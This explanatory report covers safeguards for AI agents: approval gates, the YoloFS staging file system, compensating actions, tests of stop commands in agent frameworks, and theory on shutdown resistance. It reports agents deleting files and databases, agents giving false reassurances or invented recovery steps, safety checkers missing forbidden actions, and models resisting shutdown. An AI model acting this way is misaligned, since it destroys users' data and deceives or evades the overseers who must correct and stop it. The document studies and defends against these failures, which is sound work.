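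Claude classified each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so they checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Some of the riskiest calls may also have been simulations or security tests.

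Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

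The results on approval fatigue support that argument, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection. Claude classified the reasons for interrupting, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop earlier.

A developer also has to interrupt the agent before the action becomes irreversible, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Watching and stepping in suits work that the developer can review and undo. An irreversible step needs a person's approval first, and the software must wait for the answer before acting, which some agent frameworks fail to do.

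### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Some developers and researchers hold that only fixed rules outside the model can guard irreversible steps. *Parallax* (2026) makes this case and describes a system that combines fixed rules with model-based checks. In a test with 50 legitimate actions, the fixed rules blocked none, while the model-based evaluator's verdicts varied from run to run. With so few actions tested, the fixed rules could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

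There is good evidence that Claude Code's checker, unlike a fixed rule, can give different answers about the same action. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 forbidden actions through it three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. If a user tells the agent not to publish code, the classifier treats the instruction as a boundary. But the instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic advises users to add a deny rule if they want "a hard guarantee".

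The opposing view is that fixed rules cannot account for context. Even the allow rule for "npm test" can be dangerous, since in the reconstruction of the Replit incident, running the tests wiped the live database. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the same build command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

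They tested several checkers on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also did hidden damage. Without any approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. A checker based mainly on fixed rules reduced this only to 69.6%. Auto mode did little better, at 62.7%, because the classifier did not see what the command would do either.

Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that uses a form of staging. It runs each command in a sandbox without network access, shows a second model what changed, and keeps or discards the result. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, but the result makes sense because the second model could see the damage before it became permanent. Caper cannot protect payments or e-mails in the same way, because their real effects occur outside the sandbox.

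Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a rule doesn't have to account for context if it is applied in the right place, and that a narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database. But such a rule also blocks legitimate work, and developers who are blocked too often tend to remove the rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

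A compromise is to write down the boundaries and let a model apply them. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that eleven models caught 79% to 89% of violations when given only definitions of the rules. With examples added, they caught 95% to 99%, and every model raised fewer false alarms.

A model may still fail to enforce a boundary it has recognised. In one run of the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. If software can enforce a boundary directly, that seems safer than letting a model weigh the boundary against its own estimate of the risk.

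For an agent that pays invoices, the bank could enforce a list of approved payees and a daily cap, and a second model could check each invoice against the purchase order. A clerk would then need to approve only new payees, which should be rare enough that the clerk can read each request.

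## Making actions reversible: the YoloFS file system

With an approval gate, people have to catch a mistake before the agent acts. If they can undo what the agent did, they can let it work and check the result afterwards. YoloFS, an experimental file system for Linux, takes this approach by keeping an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores files and gives programs access to them. The name YoloFS comes from "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), slang for letting an agent run without permission prompts.

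### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues, who developed YoloFS, began by collecting 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

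They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. Their figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and attacks, and each percentage excludes cases where the answer is unknown.

Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among cases with known recoverability, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. In one of these cases, an agent copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud leaves on a computer, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

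In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21%, the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised. In the other 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented recovery steps, which the researchers label lying.

The harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, more than the model did (168). In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own tools but not shell commands, so an agent that could not open a forbidden file with the reading tool could still print it with the command "cat". According to YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, undo features had the same gap in 22 reports, where they tracked only changes made with the harness's own tools. These gaps are a good argument for putting the controls in the file system, which handles file access by any command.

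#### Why serious harm is over-represented

US law requires reports of aviation accidents, but according to the AI Incident Database, no such requirement exists for AI systems. A developer who can repair a file with one command has little reason to report the damage. Even *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a study of agents' mistakes in a personal project, had no record of minor ones corrected in chat.

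This can greatly distort the percentages. Suppose agents cause 1,000 mishaps with files, and 50 of them (5%) permanently destroy data. If people report half of those 50 but only 4% of the other 950, they will file 25 reports of permanent loss and 38 of recoverable damage, so permanent loss will make up about 40% of the reports. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the study's 40% can't be read as the share of all agent mistakes that are permanent. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of all tool calls, not only of mistakes.

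The 68% probably has a similar bias, because people rarely have a reason to complain about an agent that notices and repairs its own mistake. Silent leaks bias the figure in the opposite direction. In 8% of the cases where it is known whether the affected user noticed, the user never did, and security researchers reported the problem.

The reports are better evidence of how people discover harm. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines 30 public episodes with coding agents in detail. In none of them did the person describe noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the person noticed only after the damage. Yan favoured well-documented cases, so these counts are not rates either, but they show why being able to undo an agent's actions matters.

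The problem continued after the study. In July 2026 the developer Simon Willison published a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Sottiaux said this most commonly happened when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory so that it could use a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake (Willison, 2026).

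### Staging, snapshots and permissions

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real file system. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the command changes only the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the real file in place. The agent sees a normal set of files with all its changes applied.

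At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes. Staging therefore makes changes final when the user accepts them rather than when a command runs.

Snapshots let the agent undo a single command without losing the whole session. By default, YoloFS takes one after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can then "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

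Taking snapshots would be impractical if each one slowed the computer down, so YoloFS keeps only the current arrangement of files in memory and writes each change to a journal, from which it can rebuild earlier arrangements on request. Creating new files and reading unchanged ones took no longer as snapshots accumulated. OverlayFS, a standard Linux tool that the researchers adapted for comparison, failed at about 50 snapshots.

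Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. The user can set each path (the location of a file or folder) to one of five policies: allow, read-only, deny, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program involved. The user can decide once or save a rule for next time. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the operation.

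The developers call this progressive permission because the user can add rules as the need for them arises during the work. Unlike Claude Code's deny rules, a YoloFS rule that protects a folder works the same way whether the agent uses "rm", a Python script or a program it has just written.

### A packaging command that deletes the source code

In one of the researchers' tests, a user asks an agent to package a small project. The usual command, "make package", looks harmless but starts a chain of scripts that also deletes the project's source code.

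Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the command and lost the files. With YoloFS, the same command ran without a permission prompt, and the following happened:

1. The scripts deleted the source folder, the README file and the licence. YoloFS marked them as absent, while the real files stayed where they were.
2. YoloFS took a snapshot and gave the agent a list of the changes, including the three deletions.
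3. The agent judged that packaging should not delete source code and travelled back to the previous snapshot, which restored the files in its view.
4. It then read through the chain of scripts and found the cause.

The agent only had to recognise that the command's result was wrong, which is often easier than predicting the result beforehand. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues tested, relies on the same advantage but has a second model decide. In YoloFS, the agent judges its own work first and the user makes the final decision.

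That final decision matters because the agent can misjudge what it sees. In a similar test, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The real source folder was still intact, but the user would have deleted it by committing the changes without reading the list.

### Test results

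The packaging and deployment tasks belong to a set of 11, each with a routine command that does hidden damage. In some, the command was a short script, and anyone who read it could see the damage; in others, it was a compiled program without source code. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage. They also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, to see whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. YoloFS ran with Claude Code and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

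| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; changes stayed staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
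| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

No real file changed in any of the 11 tasks with YoloFS, which is what staging should achieve. The tests don't show whether a person would have rejected the three remaining sets of changes, because a program played the user. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* credits YoloFS with catching the damage in all 11 tasks and Codex with catching it in none. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex, since both systems left some decisions to the user. But the user would have had different information, because Codex asked whether it could run a command outside its sandbox, while YoloFS would have shown that the source folder was gone.

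The agent's result of 8 out of 11 is also imprecise. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing folder was easy to notice. In a separate speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files from work on the Linux kernel, too many for anyone to check one by one.

On the routine tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions by more than half, mainly because work inside the project needed no permission. The count includes permission requests but not the final review. For a task with a single operation, adding one review would raise the total from 0.4 to 1.4, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The saving is more convincing for a long session, where one review can replace dozens of prompts, although approval fatigue could affect that review too.

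Changes that wait for review can also conflict with other people's work. YoloFS gives agents working at the same time separate views of the files, but leaves other systems to combine the results. Waghmare and Sufi tested one way of combining changes when undoing an agent's edit, which compares the original text, the agent's version and the current version. It preserved a colleague's later edits to a separate paragraph, but left the decision to a person when the edits overlapped.

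### Compensating actions

YoloFS can stage only changes made through the file system, so discarding staged files does not recall an e-mail or reverse a payment that the agent has already sent. YoloFS would not have staged the deletion at PocketOS either, because the agent sent it as a request to Railway's servers, where only Railway could add a delay.

For actions outside the file system, the closest thing to undo is often a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces the method to the saga pattern from database research, which dates from 1987. The developer splits a long task into steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ and gives each step *a*ᵢ a compensating action *c*ᵢ. If step *k* + 1 fails, the software runs

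*c*ₖ, *c*ₖ₋₁, …, *c*₁

so that it cancels the most recent step first. A travel agent (the software kind) that has booked a hotel and a car but cannot get a flight would cancel the car, then the hotel.

Compensation rarely restores the earlier state exactly. A hotel may keep a fee after a cancellation, and correcting a message does not make readers forget the original. Even inside a database, reversing an action in the obvious way can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi undid the creation of a table by deleting it, which also erased a row that someone else had added since. The database then looked just as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have missed the lost row.

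Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to give language-model agents a general undo through GoEX, a system for running the agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. GoEX pairs each action with an undo action, which either a developer supplies or the model generates. For databases and files, it can try a generated pair in an isolated copy first. For requests to online services, it records whether the reversal worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for learning how to remove a calendar entry, but not for a large payment, where even one failed reversal is too many.

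Patil and colleagues proposed "damage confinement" for actions without an undo, such as sending e-mail. A user might let the agent read e-mail but not send it, or give it access to the messaging service Slack but not to a bank. This is an action limit, so it reduces the harm an agent can do but doesn't make that harm reversible. They also gave deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but a recipient may have already read the message.

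Later systems prepare more carefully for undoing actions. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool first saves whatever is needed to reverse its action, such as a full copy of a database the agent is about to delete. *POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems. SagaLLM (2025) generates compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that works backwards through a list of completed actions. Such features are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

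### Holding messages and payments back

When no compensating action is good enough, the software can delay the action. Atomix, another experimental system, combines the two methods. In an example from *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but queues the e-mail and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail. If everything succeeds, it sends the e-mail.

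The researchers tested this with 500 workflows that should have ended without an e-mail, for example because a step had failed or timed out. With compensation alone, 400 of the e-mails went out. Restoring the agent's saved state and trying again let 200 out. Atomix sent none, and in 500 other workflows it delivered every e-mail it should have sent. But when the researchers mislabelled the e-mail tool so that Atomix did not hold back its messages, 300 of the 500 unwanted e-mails went out. The protection therefore depends on someone classifying each tool correctly, and Sufi's disagreements with the draft labels for reversibility show that this can be hard.

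Atomix also does not check whether a message or payment is correct. If an agent takes the wrong account number from an old invoice and every step succeeds, Atomix will release the payment on schedule. A delay helps with a wrong inference only if a person or program checks for it before the release.

Cordon, a system with a similar queue, adds such a check. It keeps local changes staged, holds back outgoing actions and examines the whole task before releasing anything. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a log containing a password-like key, summarises the log and sends the summary to colleagues on Slack. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they could leak the key. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues tested their own system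 on risks they had chosen, so it would probably do less well in ordinary use.

Holding actions back can also cause problems. A warning about a server failure loses its value if it has to wait until the task is finished, and an agent sometimes needs the reply to one e-mail before it can write the next. A queue also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed together. If Atomix releases two payments and the second fails, the first has already gone through, and the software can only record what happened and alert a person.

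## When a stop command does not stop the agent: tests of six agent frameworks

Approval gates and queues for outgoing messages work only if the software waits. Developers often leave this to an agent framework, a ready-made library for building harnesses. It runs the agent loop and offers commands to pause an agent, reject an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested such commands in six widely used open-source frameworks. In all six, an action could still take effect after a command that should have prevented it.

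### What an operator expects

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers using the company's Python agent framework, describes how to "pause agent execution until a person approves or rejects" a sensitive request. Its example is a customer-support agent that can cancel orders and send e-mails. The operator would probably expect nothing to reach the customer during the pause.

Khan turns expectations like this into four conditions:

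1. **Pause:** an action that needs approval does not happen until someone has decided.
2. **Rejection:** a rejected action never happens, even if the software submits it again.
3. **Resumption:** an action that has already happened does not happen again when the run continues.
4. **Cancellation and timeout:** after someone cancels a run or its time runs out, none of its remaining actions take effect.

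The conditions apply only to effects outside the agent, so a cancelled program may keep computing for a while as long as it sends no e-mail and moves no money.

### An e-mail sent during the pause

Suppose a shop's agent handles a complaint. In a single step, the model requests an $80 refund and an e-mail telling the customer the money is on its way. The developer requires approval for refunds but not for e-mails.

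1. The framework starts both requests at the same time, which is faster than running them one after the other.
2. The refund reaches the approval gate, and the framework asks a clerk to decide.
3. The e-mail has no gate of its own, so the framework sends it.
4. The clerk sees that the customer has already had a refund and rejects the new one, but the customer has a message promising the money.

Khan calls this a sibling leak because the gate suspends only its own branch of the work while a sibling branch continues. A faster decision at the gate would not help. In one test, the second action reached an outside server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection, and in another, changing the length of the pause made no difference.

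He also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, one of the six frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the gate ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 scheduled alongside it for a later step. The shop's developer could therefore prevent the premature e-mail by making it depend on the refund's approval.

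A framework maker could object that the software did what the developer asked, since the refund waited and nobody had required approval for the e-mail. Khan accepts that unrelated branches should be able to run during a pause, but argues that an operator who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait. In this example, it does. The expectation would fail if the developer had put the approval step on one branch and the refund on another, or if the operator thought that "pause" applied to the whole agent. It is easy to misread "pause" this way. OpenAI's guide for the JavaScript version of its framework is more precise. It says that the run pauses "at the end of that turn", so other requests from the same turn can still go ahead.

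### Results without a model

For the main comparison, Khan wrote small test programs that replaced the model with a fixed script, so the results reflect the framework's behaviour, not a model's choices. He got the same result for each test in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Another action goes ahead during a pause | An action happens twice after resuming | An action happens after cancellation | An action happens after a timeout |
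|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | The action happens, then the timeout is reported |

The leak during a pause appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. These five represent four designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

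### Actions that happen twice

LangGraph divides an agent's work into units called nodes. If a node pauses for approval, LangGraph restarts it from the beginning when the agent resumes. A node that charges a customer's card and then pauses for approval to ship the goods will charge the card again once someone approves the shipment.

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behaviour and advises developers to put such actions after the approval or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further, as with uniquely numbered payments. One developer asked on the company's forum how to avoid the repetition (*Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*) and complained that splitting each node in two felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". Three of the other frameworks avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work, so pausing doesn't have to cause it.

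In August, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) looked more closely at what happens when a run continues. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes "without re-running completed work", but it repeated completed steps in Khan's tests. After he forcibly killed the program and restarted it, LangGraph repeated work that it had already recorded as complete. Recording a payment before a halt therefore does not always prevent an agent from paying twice.

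One approval can also trigger an action more than once. If two copies of the approval software deliver an answer to the same request at nearly the same moment, both may carry out the refund. This happened in all ten attempts when Khan ran the copies on separate machines.

### Actions that land after a cancellation or timeout

Suppose the clerk cancels the run while a tool is preparing the refund. Many tools run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. Python has no safe way to interrupt such a thread from outside. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that it has cancelled the run, but the thread carries on and sends the refund.

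Khan found this fault in all five Python frameworks. In three of them, cancellation worked when he wrote the same tool as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the framework so that it can stop the tool. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even for asynchronous code. Whether a stop command works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the operator never sees.

Timeout behavior varies more across the frameworks. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the limit expired. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only once the action was complete. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt. This is inconvenient, but the developer learns about the problem before anyone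 relies on the limit.

Later releases have not removed these gaps. For *Airlock* (2026), Zhan, Forough and colleagues reviewed the official documentation and software of several frameworks in November. When someone cancels a LangGraph run, a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's framework still does not stop synchronous tools, which keep control until they finish, and CrewAI has no stop or cancel command of its own. The gap also exists in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, under which a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

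### How often real models trigger the leak

The leak during a pause happens only when a model requests two things at once. Khan first gave models ten tasks that each combined one consequential action with harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, requested the action and a lookup together in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

He then connected four models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. The consequential action happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%.

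| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The probability of a leak is the product of two factors:

Pr[leak] = Pr[requests arrive together] × Pr[leak | requests arrive together]

The second factor was 1 for every model that made such requests, as expected, because the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 18% therefore measures how often these models combined their requests on tasks chosen because they encourage doing so, which makes it a poor estimate of how often deployed agents leak.

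Khan also looked at τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers that simulates customer-service work for shops and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. The fault mostly did not surface on these tasks, though GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action.

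That habit offers limited protection because it depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. He chose those jobs to elicit simultaneous requests, but they are not unusual. A refund followed by an e-mail is the same kind of job, and in τ-bench itself, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. A newer model might combine its requests more or less often than GPT-4o.

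### One author's study

Khan is an independent researcher who also built the repair that the study recommends, and none of the framework makers seems to have responded publicly to the study. Other sources support some of his findings. LangChain itself describes the repeated execution, and Zhan and colleagues agree with him in their review about the limits of cancellation. LangGraph's maintainers also have an open issue about nodes with several pending approvals.

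There is less evidence of the leak during a pause outside Khan's own tests. He collected 13 public reports of failed stop commands, of which 5 concern parallel approvals. None of those five users reports that another action went ahead while they were deciding. Users may not notice, since an e-mail sent during the pause looks like any other sent e-mail. The mechanism is still plausible because it follows from how the frameworks schedule parallel work, and anyone with the software can check it.

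### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must ask for permission immediately before it acts. Each request carries the name of the run and a label for the action, such as "refund for order 1234". SoundGate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this label in this run, it refuses the repeat.
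3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides. Otherwise it releases it.

With SoundGate, the refund can happen only once, and a thread that keeps running after a cancellation cannot issue it. But during a pause, SoundGate still releases the e-mail while the refund waits, unless the developer has marked the e-mail as needing approval. According to OpenAI, marking the e-mail in OpenAI's framework would also hold it back, so an external gate adds little during a pause. It helps more with cancellations and, in LangGraph, with repeated actions.

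With SoundGate in place, the number of leaks in the live tests fell from 215 to 0 of 1,200, and none of the faults Khan had found got past it in any of the six frameworks. He also used mathematical proof tools on a model of the gate's logic, which helped him find and fix a defect. He used extensive testing to check that the actual program behaves like the model, which is weaker evidence than a proof of the program itself.

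SoundGate adds little delay. A request to the gate took a median of about 53 microseconds on a workstation, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when SoundGate first saved each decision to disk so that the record would survive a crash. In 20 τ-bench conversations with the gate, all 20 legitimate changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds in conversations that lasted over half a minute. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide. If SoundGate fails, the tools must not act, so an outage also stops legitimate work.

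The harder requirement is that every action that can change something must go through the gate. Connecting a Python tool to SoundGate takes only 22 lines of code, but a developer has to find every tool that can make changes, and any forgotten tool bypasses the gate. Khan therefore also tested operating system restrictions that let tools open network connections only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which the developer is likely to notice. Such a restriction could have blocked the improvised request that deleted PocketOS's database, whereas a check built into the agent's regular tools would not have caught it. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, because a tool can use them to affect other programs without a network connection.

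If the software creates a new label each time it retries a payment, SoundGate treats the retry as a separate payment and can release both.

### Halting a process and preventing its effects

An operator who presses "cancel" usually wants to prevent an effect, but most frameworks offer a command that halts a process. Each can happen without the other. After SoundGate has blocked a cancelled run, a leftover thread may keep computing harmlessly. Killing the whole program stops its threads but does not recall a payment that has passed its commit point.

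The difference grows when several agents share information. Zhan and colleagues built a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with one wrong entry, and the assistant sent wrong commands to a desk lamp. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the planner's schedule did not reduce the average of 13 wrong commands that followed, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking commands to every device protected the lamp but also stopped a separate agent that was working correctly.

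The Airlock system records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions that the bad information could affect. It prevented all the wrong lamp commands after the alarm and let the unaffected agent keep working. One version cut off only the assistant's access to the lamp, so the assistant could keep answering users, but its answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

Airlock also depends on its records arriving in time. In a stress test with 63 agents, the central log fell behind, typically by more than half a minute, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one harmful action after the alarm.

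## Models that resist shutdown: the experiments and the theory

The failures in Khan's main tests came from the frameworks, but the model can also cause a stop to fail. Shutdown resistance means that a model prevents or delays its own halting, for instance by interfering with the program meant to switch it off. Theorists predicted it before language models could act as agents, and experiments have since found it in some models.

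### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

A goal-directed AI agent may have a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not fear death, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this basic argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose an agent's only aim is to pay as many invoices as possible. It has 100 left, and there is a 5% chance that a clerk will switch it off before it starts on them. On average, the risk of shutdown means five fewer invoices paid. If disabling the switch takes as long as paying two invoices, the agent can expect to pay three more by disabling it. Theorists call self-preservation an "instrumentally convergent" goal because it helps in the same way with many different final goals.

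The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this argument proves less than it seems to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several aims, possibly including respect for people's wishes. If defying the clerk counted as heavily as losing ten invoices, the agent in the example would leave the switch alone. The agent has a reason to resist, but whether it does depends on everything else it gives weight to.

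### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting works much like an approval gate. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

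Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth 0. A faultless person would veto only the bad action, so the two main options are worth:

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot therefore gains by keeping the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person decides rationally, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

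People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot estimates that it would serve them better by bypassing the switch.

The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the robot is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the chance that the person errs, so waiting is better only if *e* is below about 2%. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong.

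The constant error rate is a simplification. In the original model, people err more often when less is at stake. For example, a person might wrongly veto the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one, which matters more, only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting at once.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way. If approval fatigue leads a person to approve everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and the robot gains nothing by keeping the switch.

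The game suggests that designers should keep a robot uncertain about what people want. But a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is not much use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what it needs another way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

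### Thornley's theorems and his way out

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for an agent: it should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about how hard it is to satisfy all three together.

The first concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tampered with the button. This agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. Such agents will often do this even when they have to give something up. *The Shutdown Problem* also shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it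 will sacrifice to control the button. This is a problem for developers, who want agents that can work towards distant goals.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent does not care about tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A shutdown request likewise gives an agent evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes would count defying the request as a bad result in itself. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, and it is a fair reply if training does produce such agents. Thornley doubts that developers can easily train an aversion to tampering, so he and Thorstad disagree partly about what training achieves.

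In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Of two one-hour runs, such an agent prefers the one in which it pays more invoices, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run with five paid invoices and a one-hour run with thirty. Since a shutdown only makes a run shorter, the agent has no reason to spend effort preventing it.

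Having no preference between the two runs is different from ranking them equally. If the agent ranked them equally, it would prefer a one-hour run with 31 invoices to the ten-minute run, and would again have a reason to stay on. An agent with no preference between them would still have none after that improvement.

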